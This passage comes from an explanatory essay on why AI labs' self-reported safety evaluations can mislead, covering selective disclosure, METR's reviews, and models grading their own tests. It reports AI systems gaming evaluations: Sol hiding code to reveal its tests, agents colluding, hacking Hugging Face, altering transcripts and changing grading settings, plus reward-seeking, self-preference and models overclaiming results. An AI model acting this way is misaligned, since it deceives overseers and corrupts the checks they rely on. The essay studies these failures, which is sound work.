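If only one lab in a hundred has no result, *c* is 0.09, so labs can still hide the worst 9% of results because readers can't be sure whether a silent lab ran a test. This also assumes that readers think carefully about why a lab is silent. If they assumed that a silent lab was average, labs could hide every score below 50.

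Labs also have legitimate reasons to withhold information. Details of a successful attack could help criminals. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), a lab that publishes how much computing power it gives its internal models could push competitors into a race. But developers may also be reluctant to publish stress-test results that show their safeguards are weak. An outsider who sees a gap in a report usually can't tell which reason applies.

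Publishing a selection of results can mislead more than publishing none. Milgrom found that a salesman who has *N* facts about a product but can convey only *k* of them reports the *k* most favourable. Suppose a lab runs ten independent tests, each equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 100, and publishes the best three. On average, those three scores will be about 82, while the mean of all ten will be 50. Milgrom's buyer knows how many facts there are and assumes that each unreported one is no better than the worst one reported. A reader who thinks the lab ran only three tests has no reason to make that correction.

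The remedy is for someone other than the lab to keep the list of tests, or to hold logs from which anyone could reconstruct it. Medical researchers register their trials in advance for much the same reason. Once outsiders know that a test took place, they will again be suspicious if the lab doesn't report the result, which gives the lab a reason to publish it, even if it still writes its own report. Without such a list, an approver outside the lab would be no better able than anyone else to tell whether the lab had withheld a result or never run the test.

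Outside reviewers with access to the lab can help, provided that the lab can't cut what they write. Charnock and colleagues propose limits on redaction similar to those proposed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei would let a lab remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. The exception for commercial sensitivity is the weak point, because a finding that a flagship product is dangerous is both unfavourable and commercially sensitive. Someone other than the lab would have to decide whether such a finding could be removed.

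### Testing until something passes

Labs save and test many checkpoints while training a model. Suppose every checkpoint is unsafe, but each has a 5% chance of passing the safety test by mistake. If the test results are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 checkpoints passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 50 checkpoints, it is 92%.

The lab can then release the checkpoint that passed and truthfully report that it did. Assume again that 30% of models are safe, that a model's checkpoints are either all safe or all unsafe, and that safe ones always pass. If the lab tested one checkpoint and it passed, the model is 90% likely to be safe. If the lab tested 20 and would have released any that passed, the probability is 40%. The two reports could be identical, even though the approver with a 50% standard should accept the model in the first case and refuse it in the second.

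Real checkpoints are not independent, because those from the same training run resemble each other. A test will often give the same result on one checkpoint as on the next, whether that result is right or wrong. If all 20 checkpoints always got the same result, the chance of a false pass would still be 5%. But labs also change the model in response to the tests it fails, which can push the chance of a false pass above 64%.

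The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist made this second point about Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, which the company released in May 2025. On nostalgebraist's reading, Anthropic ran the same evaluations on many checkpoints, used the results to guide further training and would presumably stop once enough of the evaluations came out well. A lab that keeps training until its model passes most of its tests is bound to release a model that passes them, so the results are poor evidence about the model.

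Two kinds of bad model could pass the tests. One detects when it is being tested and behaves well in order to be released. The other has learned to behave well in the situations that the tests cover, but is still easily led to behave badly in others. nostalgebraist doubted that Opus 4 was deceptive, but thought that a company that had released a deceptive model by mistake might have published much the same document.

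Anthropic staff who worked on the assessment disputed parts of this description. They said they had relied mostly on open-ended searches for bad behaviour rather than a fixed set of tests, and had documented some problems without seriously trying to train them away. When they had used one evaluation heavily in training, they gave more weight to others. They added that they had not offered the assessment as proof that the model was safe. But they acknowledged that they had not deliberately held back any evaluation until the end. One also accepted that open-ended searching only postpones the difficulty, because a lab could keep training until its best searchers found nothing.

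Discarding a model that fails a test is importantly different from training it until it passes, as Matt MacDermott explains in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025). In his example, 90% of a lab's ideas for training a model produce a misaligned one, meaning a model with goals its developers did not intend. The lab also has a test that gives the right answer 90% of the time.

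If the lab discards each model that fails and starts again with another idea, the first model to pass is 50% likely to be aligned, because out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones pass. If the lab instead trains the model to pass the test, the figure is probably about 10%, the same as with no test. MacDermott assumes that a small change is enough to make a failing model pass while leaving it misaligned, and training is likely to find that change before it finds one that makes the model aligned.

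He compares this with looking for someone who speaks French. Asking strangers to translate a sentence works well if they have not seen it before. But if a poster announces the sentence and offers a large prize for translating it, people who speak no French will look up the translation.

One reader objected that the lab's ideas are unlikely to succeed or fail independently. Alignment may be easy, so that many of them work, or hard, so that almost none do. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all the ideas work and a 90% chance that none do. A lab that keeps trying will eventually get a pass in either case, so outsiders learn nothing from the pass, and the chance that the model is aligned stays at 10%. In that case, discarding failed models is no better than training against the test.

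The number of failures would still be informative if the lab published it. In this all-or-nothing case, a model that passes at the first attempt is 50% likely to be aligned. That probability falls to 10% if the first pass comes at the second attempt, and to about 1% if it comes at the third. If the lab reports only the successful attempt, readers can't tell which of these probabilities applies.

The best answer to nostalgebraist's argument, which nostalgebraist also recommended, is to hold some tests back. The lab can train with any other evaluations, then run the held-out tests on the final checkpoint before release. In the example with 20 checkpoints, passing one further test with the same 5% error rate would raise the probability of safety from 40% to 93%, if the two tests' errors were unrelated. If the held-out test closely resembled the ones used in training, a model could pass it for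 the same bad reasons, and the probability would hardly rise.

Held-out tests also become less reliable with reuse. When a model fails one, the lab will try to fix the fault and test again, so the test begins to influence training. An evaluator needs a supply of new tests, or audits by people who use their own methods to look for problems and do not share those methods with the training team.

A lab can't use the tests it holds back to improve the model. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, treats this as a choice of which measures to train on and which to hold back, since how well a developer can measure alignment depends on the ones held back. Training against tests may well make models safer, and nostalgebraist argues only that a lab should not then count a pass on those tests as independent evidence.

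To prevent this kind of selection, the people who train the model must not also control the final test. Execution must be separate from recording, and the evaluator must have custody of the held-out questions. An outside approver who sees only the final passing result gains no protection. Hiring an outside evaluator is not enough if the evaluator tests every checkpoint and sends detailed results back to the training team, because the evaluator then becomes part of the training process, even if it is formally independent.

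### How hard the testers try

Readers usually see a test score without seeing how much work went into it. Milgrom (1981) analysed a similar problem, in which an employer sees a venture's profit but not how hard the manager worked. If higher profits are a sign of more effort, the employer can encourage effort by paying more when profits are high.

A lab's incentives depend on the test. On a coding benchmark that customers read, a high score helps sell the model, so the lab has good reason to test it with the best tools, instructions and settings. On a test for a dangerous ability, a high score can bring delay, restrictions and expensive safeguards, so the lab gains from a low score. One way to get a low score is to put less effort into the tools, instructions and settings.

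A model's score can depend heavily on how many attempts the testers allow. A model that succeeds in 20% of its attempts at each task in a set of hacking problems will score about 20% if it gets one attempt per task. If it gets ten independent attempts and a task counts as solved when any of them works, it will score about 89%, because the chance of ten failures is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If the danger threshold is 60%, the model is well below it with one attempt and well above it with ten. A lab could use one attempt in its safety report and ten in its advertising, and describe both methods accurately in a footnote.

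Effort matters most when the result is that nothing happened. Suppose that a model either lacks a dangerous skill completely or succeeds in 2% of attempts, and that the two are equally likely at the start. If every attempt fails, the remaining chance that the model has the skill depends on the number of attempts:

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Chance of this result if the model has the skill | Remaining chance that it has the skill |
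|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 45% |
| 50 | 36% | 27% |
| 200 | 2% | 2% |

Ten failures are almost no evidence of safety, although "the model did not succeed in testing" would be true of any row. A two per cent success rate would hardly hinder an attacker who can run a model thousands of times. Besides making more attempts, testers can try harder by writing better instructions, providing software tools, training the model further on the task or giving it more time, as with the browser attack that took GPT-6 Astra 29 hours.

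Weak testing also makes safeguards look stronger than they are. If testers make only a few simple attempts to get around a filter, they will probably report that it held. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* argues that developers should publish whether they tested their safeguards and how hard they tried to bypass them. Readers could then tell whether a filter held up to an afternoon of attempts or a month of them.

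Testing a model harder does not always give a more accurate result. Redwood Research, in *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, cautioned that with enough optimisation pressure it might be possible to make any model look misaligned. This is less of a worry when testing for abilities, because a model that produces a working attack has shown that it can. But if testers search through a million strange prompts until one produces a threat, they have learned little about how the model behaves in ordinary use. So although a lab could mislead readers by testing too little, an evaluator who benefits from alarming findings could also mislead them by trying too hard.

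Evaluators who gain nothing from a low score have no motive to test weakly, but they may still be unable to test thoroughly. Outsiders with little time, little computing power and ordinary customer access will also honestly report few dangerous abilities. With Astra, OpenAI's own staff saw the most serious attacks succeed, while the outside testers at Irregular did not. Separating recording from the lab could therefore make this problem worse unless the evaluator also gets deep access to the model, which the lab controls through its custody of the weights. Separating authorisation wouldn't help if the approver simply accepted the score, though an approver could refuse to consider results from fewer than a minimum number of attempts or hours.

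## What have checks of labs' own results found?

Outsiders who checked labs' results have found a few clear errors. More often they have objected to a choice, such as how to word a survey or score a test, or found that readers hadn't been told a relevant fact. None of the best-documented cases involves invented data. Most of the detail comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and reviews labs' risk reports.

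### Errors

In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from AI models automating research as "very low". The fear is that a model able to do research by itself could advance a field, above all AI, faster than anyone could deal with the dangers. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, already scored near the top of most of the company's autonomy tests, so they could no longer measure how far it was from posing this risk. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it.

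Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR disputed that count in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), having seen the survey questions and summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations. Five of the 16 participants had at first given an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had changed their minds. But one of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different".

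The correct result was therefore fifteen people who thought it less than 50% likely and one who did not say. METR called the miscount a significant issue, its term for a problem that adds real uncertainty but does not overturn the main conclusion. Readers could not have found the error because the evidence was in private correspondence. METR published a second version of its review on the assumption that Anthropic would correct the sentence. It also expected Anthropic to restore the word "modest", which the company had left out of its description of the survey. The omission made it seem that staff had ruled out more than they had.

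Anthropic found another error itself. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's search had missed a batch of transcripts, which staff came across in August while collecting transcripts for METR. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious, and published the correction in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

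Anthropic deserves credit for that correction, but it may have found the missing batch in August only because it was preparing to show its files to someone else. Similarly, a hospital storekeeper who expects an auditor on Friday will probably recount the gloves on Thursday. Reviewers' published findings leave out this effect of preparing for a review, so they understate what a review does.

### Choices about questions and scores

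METR's larger objections to the February report were about the survey's design. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would have ticked the same box, so even 16 identical answers could not have shown that the risk was very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

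The survey's wording also hinted at the answer Anthropic expected. At the top of the form, Anthropic told staff that the survey was one of its main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and it put the most important question in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR considered this a minor fault.

Anthropic followed up only with the five people, out of 16, whose answers implied more risk. Suppose two of those five had misread the question, and so had two of the other eleven. Talking to all 16 would have corrected four answers and still left five that implied more risk, whereas talking only to the five would have left three. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

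METR also doubted that employees can judge such things accurately. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them down by 19%. METR thought Anthropic had asked about too narrow a danger, the full automation of research. AI progress could speed up enormously even if people still chose the research direction, while models wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analysed the results.

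METR wrote that on Anthropic's evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it was automating a field of research.

Anthropic seems to have been right about the risk, but it had not shown this. The months of public use are good evidence, but Anthropic could not have had it in February. If a lab used the same survey on a more capable model, it could get the same reassuring answer even when the danger was real, and nobody would have months of harmless use to check it against.

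How a test is scored can matter as much as its questions. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, under an agreement that gave OpenAI approval over what METR published. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a version without some of the usual restrictions, and the model's unedited written reasoning. METR wanted to estimate Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need for the task.

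Sol made this difficult by cheating. METR detected more of it than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. It counted as cheating any attempt to score well by exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method instead of doing the task. In one case Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

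| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although Sol's behaviour is the same in every row. Suppose, for example, that a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves six honestly, fails four and cheats on ten. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the evaluator drops those ten tasks and 80% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is set at a 50% success rate, so tasks of that length are beyond the model's horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two.

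Each rule can be defended. One reason to count a stolen answer as a failure is that the model has not done the work. But finding the answer in a protected file takes skill, so someone worried about what the model could do to a company's computers might count it as a success. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which were the most informative, though this rule seems neutral. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

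METR published all three numbers but did not consider any of them robust. A lab that published only one could describe its rule accurately and still leave readers with a badly wrong idea of how uncertain the result was. METR concluded from the long-term trend in AI abilities and from other test scores that Sol could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had supplied those other scores, so the outside check still relied partly on the lab's own results.

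### Facts that readers lacked

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Labs advertise their positions on it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined 2 million of these contests, held between January 2024 and April 2025 and involving 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the leaderboard's operator let a handful of companies test many variants privately and withdraw the scores they didn't like. In the most extreme case, Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4.

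If 27 identical models each receive a score with a random error of about 10 points (one standard deviation), the top score will be about 20 points too high on average. Real variants differ, so by testing them a company also learns which style of answer voters like. Cohere, the AI company where several of the researchers worked, argued that this produced models fitted to the leaderboard rather than real progress. Cohere competes with the companies that gained most from private testing, so it had its own interest in the matter, although the team also included researchers from universities such as Princeton and Stanford.

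The operator thanked the researchers in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* and said it planned improvements after discussions with them. It has also defended private testing by saying that any provider may submit more variants. That is a reasonable answer to rivals' complaints of unfairness, but readers of the leaderboard still need to know how many variants each company tried. If every company published the best of 27 scores, the contest would be fair, but all the scores would be too high.

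The research group Epoch AI introduced the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024. It consisted of hundreds of unpublished problems, and the models of the day could solve fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%. Epoch did not disclose that OpenAI had funded the benchmark until around then.

In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, explained on the forum LessWrong that Epoch's contract had prevented it from revealing OpenAI's involvement earlier. OpenAI also had access to a large share of the problems and their solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train on them. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Besiroglu said that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them.

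OpenAI had custody, in the sense used for the hospital, of the test its own model took, including the answers. Nobody has shown that it trained o3 on the problems. But in December most readers thought the score came from an independent test that the company had never seen, and they would have read it more cautiously if they had known who held the answers.

Epoch afterwards published the terms of the arrangement and promised to tell future contributors about funding and access from the start. It also set aside about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. If a model does much better on the other problems, it has probably memorised solutions. In April 2025 Epoch itself tested the publicly released version of o3, which scored about 10%. Epoch noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a stronger set-up, and that the two tests used different selections of problems.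 The gap is therefore good evidence that the December figure depended on how OpenAI ran its test, but not that OpenAI cheated.

The most consequential omission was in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). In the public version, the company said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic expressed more doubt in the private version. The company's central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

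The number two matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold as progress, plausibly caused by AI, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The public statement that the factor was "less than two" accurately reported the central estimate of 1.97. But nobody can measure the speed of research to within 2%, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

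METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November, almost three months after Anthropic's report became public. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models covered, those that existed on 15 July, was low. But it thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR had unusually good access for this work. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave it test scores for unreleased models, metrics from training runs and time with researchers, though METR neither requested nor received permission to use the unreleased models itself. Most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or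 3. The main statistical analysis gave a factor of 1.9, but changing only the assumption about how difficulty is spread across the test questions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Outsiders cannot repeat most of this reasoning. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. That may well be a sound reason, since a method for speeding up AI research is a trade secret and could be dangerous to spread. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who serves as its responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Readers still benefit from having METR's judgement, because METR has much less to gain than Anthropic from a reassuring answer.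 But METR thought readers had to rely on that judgement "much more than would be ideal".

In the same week, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. This warning was stronger than its public statement in August, although its models had improved since then. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Speaking for herself, she read METR's evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

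METR's review of another part of the August report was based on less information. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could examine the argument but not the data behind it, so they would have had little chance of catching something like the missing survey answer. Anthropic could have vetoed or cut the review. It made no cuts, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions at its request.

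### Findings against a lab's own interest

Labs also publish results that embarrass them. In the August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low, and revealed that it had a model it did not plan to release. It also disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run on its contractors' conversations for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The lapse covered 133 million chats, according to The Next Web (*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). OpenAI also published an unfavorable result when it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for hacking.

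The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the labs, had doubted that the risk reports would be worth much. He changed his mind in *Anthropic Risk Report* because Anthropic had revealed alarming facts that it did not have to disclose. His new view depended on the company not silently leaving out the worst facts.

Readers can't check that condition, because they don't know how many faults the company found. Still, these disclosures are evidence against the simplest suspicion, that a lab holding every role publishes only good news. OpenAI had told METR about internal incidents in which its model Sol tried to conceal misbehaviour, and METR similarly took this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice and report something worse.

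The reviewers have also mostly agreed with the labs' main conclusions. METR picked out five claims from the automated-research section of the February report, agreed with four and was uncertain about the fifth, even though it found significant problems in the reasoning behind three of them. In *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger that Opus 4.6 might secretly undermine Anthropic's work, METR thought the company had generally presented its evidence clearly. So far METR has mainly found weakly supported conclusions rather than false ones. This is reassuring about the models it reviewed, but less so about the methods, which the labs will keep using as their models become more capable.

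The number of faults outsiders have found at each lab is a poor way to rank the labs, because outsiders have checked some labs more than others. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, includes seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's reports, models and monitoring between October 2025 and November 2026, and three of OpenAI's work. It includes none of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. In two of these projects, the labs let outsiders spend three weeks attacking the internal systems that monitor their AI agents, at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in October. Both times the attackers found weaknesses that the lab had not known about.

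A lab that doesn't let reviewers in has no such public list of weaknesses. If a reviewer finds half of a lab's faults, a lab with four faults and a reviewer will have two on the public record, while a lab with ten faults and no reviewer will have none. Anthropic appears in most of these cases because it lets METR in and allows it to publish criticism. Readers who held these findings against Anthropic would give its competitors a reason to keep reviewers out.

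## What changes when the AI system helps to test itself?

An AI model can affect its own evaluation, unlike a box of gloves in a stock count. Labs now use models to write test code, grade answers and summarise logs, and the model doing this work is often the one being tested or a closely related one.

Unlike a maths problem with one right answer, a transcript hundreds of pages long needs a grader to judge whether the model behaved deceptively. Labs have far more transcripts than their staff could read, so they give each one to a second model, which scores it according to written instructions. A single figure in a system card may be the average of thousands of these scores.

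### Claude Opus 4.6 and its own test code

Anthropic disclosed in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that its staff had used the model extensively to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. The company itself identified the risk that a misaligned model could influence the tools meant to measure it. It added that as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

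Anthropic thought the risk was low for two reasons. It believed that models trained by its current methods were unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The lack of evidence is the weaker reason, because it presumably rests partly on tests that the model had helped to repair. The belief about training methods depends less on those repairs, if at all. It is still plausible that the risk was low for this model, because to corrupt its tests on purpose, Opus 4.6 would have needed both a hidden goal and the skill to get harmful changes past engineers without leaving signs elsewhere.

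Neither reason covers honest mistakes, which a model can make without a hidden goal. Suppose a hacking test crashes on 15 of its 100 tasks, and an engineer in a hurry asks the model to fix it. The model's patch stops the crash by recording those 15 tasks as failures. The test now finishes, but the score is too low by the number of those tasks the model could have solved.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra to run on other models. Astra set the models' output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Astra had no obvious stake in the result. In a test for dangerous abilities, the same mistake would have made the models look safer than they were.

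Anthropic divided the human work on Opus 4.6. Specialist teams wrote a report on the model's capabilities, and a separate stress-testing team criticised it before management made the decision. But a critic who reads the report without rerunning the tests is only comparing documents, and a fault in the shared code would affect them all in the same way. Code can also change results a great deal. In one automated test, an experimental version of the software around Opus 4.6 more than doubled the model's performance.

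### Graders from the same family

Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objected to the growing automation of Anthropic's evaluations and observed that most of the card consisted of Claude evaluating Claude. The practice continued. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, describes several jobs that the company gave to the model's relatives:

- Opus 4.7, the previous version, summarised transcripts from the new model's training so that staff could look for worrying behaviour.
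- Opus 4.7 also scored how well the new model followed the constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave.
- A version of Opus 4.7 without safeguards and a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, acted as investigators in about 2,600 automated test sessions.
- Mythos Preview reviewed a near-final draft of the alignment assessment, with access to internal staff discussions about it.

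The review by Mythos Preview found the assessment mostly accurate, but pointed out that no test covered training-gaming, in which a model behaves well during training to avoid being changed. Anthropic published the criticism. The UK's AI Security Institute and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, also ran their own tests, though Anthropic did most of the evaluations in-house.

Anthropic acknowledged that scores from Opus 4.7 might inherit that model's biases. To check for favouritism, it tested whether a Claude grader gave higher marks to work labelled as Claude's. This is a sensible test of one kind of bias, but it does not detect blind spots that the grader shares with the model it grades. If Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 both treat a certain unauthorised shortcut as harmless, Opus 4.7 will pass it whatever name is on the transcript. By November, Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.2 and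 Mythos 5.2 had a section on self-serving bias, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among the topics it reviews.

### How much graders favour their own work

A model that rates its own answers above others may be right, since a strong model often writes the better answer. Researchers therefore need an outside standard of quality, usually human judgement, before they can call this a bias.

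In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared models' verdicts with people's verdicts on the same pairs of answers. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and an early version of Claude gave itself one about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers thought their data too limited to determine whether models are biased towards their own answers.

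*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether models prefer their own writing because they recognise it. The researchers had models summarise news articles, then asked each model which summaries were its own. GPT-4 could tell its own unlabelled summaries from those of people and two other models about 74% of the time. When the researchers trained models to get better or worse at this recognition, the models' preference for their own summaries rose or fell with it. So even if a lab removes every name from a transcript, a grader can still respond to a familiar style.

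Those models are old, but newer ones have the same problem. Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability does not reduce self-preference and can make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). An unsigned research note, *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, reports that a grader built on GPT-5 agreed with human experts 66% of the time when judging complex professional work, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The small gap makes automated grading attractive, but the grader agreed less with the experts when it judged work by OpenAI's own stronger models, where a lab most needs accurate grades.

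The most recent evidence comes from ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six leading models tasks from Epoch's own work, and people graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. No model met the standard on any task, but the models still preferred their own output to better work by people. In a related Epoch test, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gains. Their summary is subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

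Even a modest bias can change a ranking. If two models are equally good, each should win 50 of 100 contests. But if the grader is related to one model and wrongly awards it a fifth of the contests that model should have lost, the reported result will be 60 to 40. In a safety test, the same bias would lead the grader to flag fewer transcripts, and readers would have no rival model's score to make them suspicious.

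### Models that learn what the grader wants

A model can also adapt to the grader that scores its attempts during reinforcement learning. It may learn to work out what the grader rewards and produce that, rather than learn to do the task well, as developers hope. The results look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether a model does what its grader would reward or what its users or developers want. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run without safety training, and taught each version that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose what the grader would reward. Because the versions came from the same run, the change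 probably reflects the additional reinforcement learning. But this was only one run, and a released model would also have had safety training, which might weaken the tendency or only make it harder to see.

Anthropic has seen milder signs in its own models. In about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 wrote about how it might satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity in a sample of episodes and found signs of attention to grading in around 5%. In some of these, the model had written nothing about grading, so a person or model reading only the written reasoning would miss it. Only about 0.5% seemed to involve exploiting the grader, and some of those were harmless. Anthropic called the method preliminary and the effects on behaviour modest.

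A model may also get high scores more easily from a grader in its own model family, because it can probably predict that grader's scores more accurately than those of an unrelated grader.

### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a hacking test on tens of thousands of agents (models that act on a computer by themselves). The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and some 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking the company.

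As far as METR could tell, the agents were trying to get a passing score. Some had received tasks that were impossible because of an unintended flaw in the test. They looked for a general way to deceive the automatic scorer, and seem to have broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked rather than to steal answers.

Agents also looked for ways to alter their transcripts, because they wrongly assumed that the scorer would read them to see how the agents had reached their answers. Agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that on 19 July, after the period METR investigated, five agents ran commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and obtained private grading code.

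In the hospital, this would be like a supplier changing the delivery slips and then getting into the office where the auditor kept her instructions. The agents were meant only to carry out a task, but for a time some of them also had partial custody of the logs and grading code, and some control over the record. No employee had given them these roles, and an organisation chart with perfectly separated duties would not have shown them.

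The episode also weakens the common reassurance that many separate copies of a model can check each other. These agents were separate copies by design, but they cooperated once they could communicate, and some took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the others. This doesn't show that copies would always collude, since the agents with impossible tasks shared an obvious interest in fooling the scorer, which a model reviewing a stranger's code may not have. But a lab would need evidence before treating two copies as independent checkers.

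METR had to rely on AI as well. It received about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, and its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents that METR called "often-unreliable". The work used about $400,000 of free credits, so OpenAI's models probably did some of the reading. METR was open about this, and without automated help it could have read only a small part of the evidence. But the accuracy of its count of altered transcripts depends on how well those tools detected them.

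### Separation of privilege and the Clark-Wilson model

Computer security has a principle for this kind of problem, called separation of privilege. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it in a list of design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It holds that a lock needing two keys is safer than a lock needing one, because different people, organisations or programs can hold the keys, so a single accident, deception or breach of trust is not enough to open it. A bank's safe-deposit box works this way, with one key for the customer and one for the bank.

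In an AI evaluation, the rule would prevent any model from changing test code, settings or scores on its own. A model could propose a change, but it would take effect only after someone with a separate key approved it. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, least privilege, would give each program only the access its job requires. A model taking a test needs to read the questions, use the permitted tools and submit answers, so it would have no access to the grading code or the stored logs.

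In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, described how to build segregation of duties into a computer system. Military security at the time concentrated on keeping secrets, but Clark and Wilson argued that businesses care more about preventing improper changes to their data. In their model, people can change important data only through approved procedures, and the system keeps a list of who may run which procedure on which data.

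| Part of the Clark-Wilson model | In a hospital's accounts | In an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Protected data | The ledger | Scores, logs, answer keys and settings |
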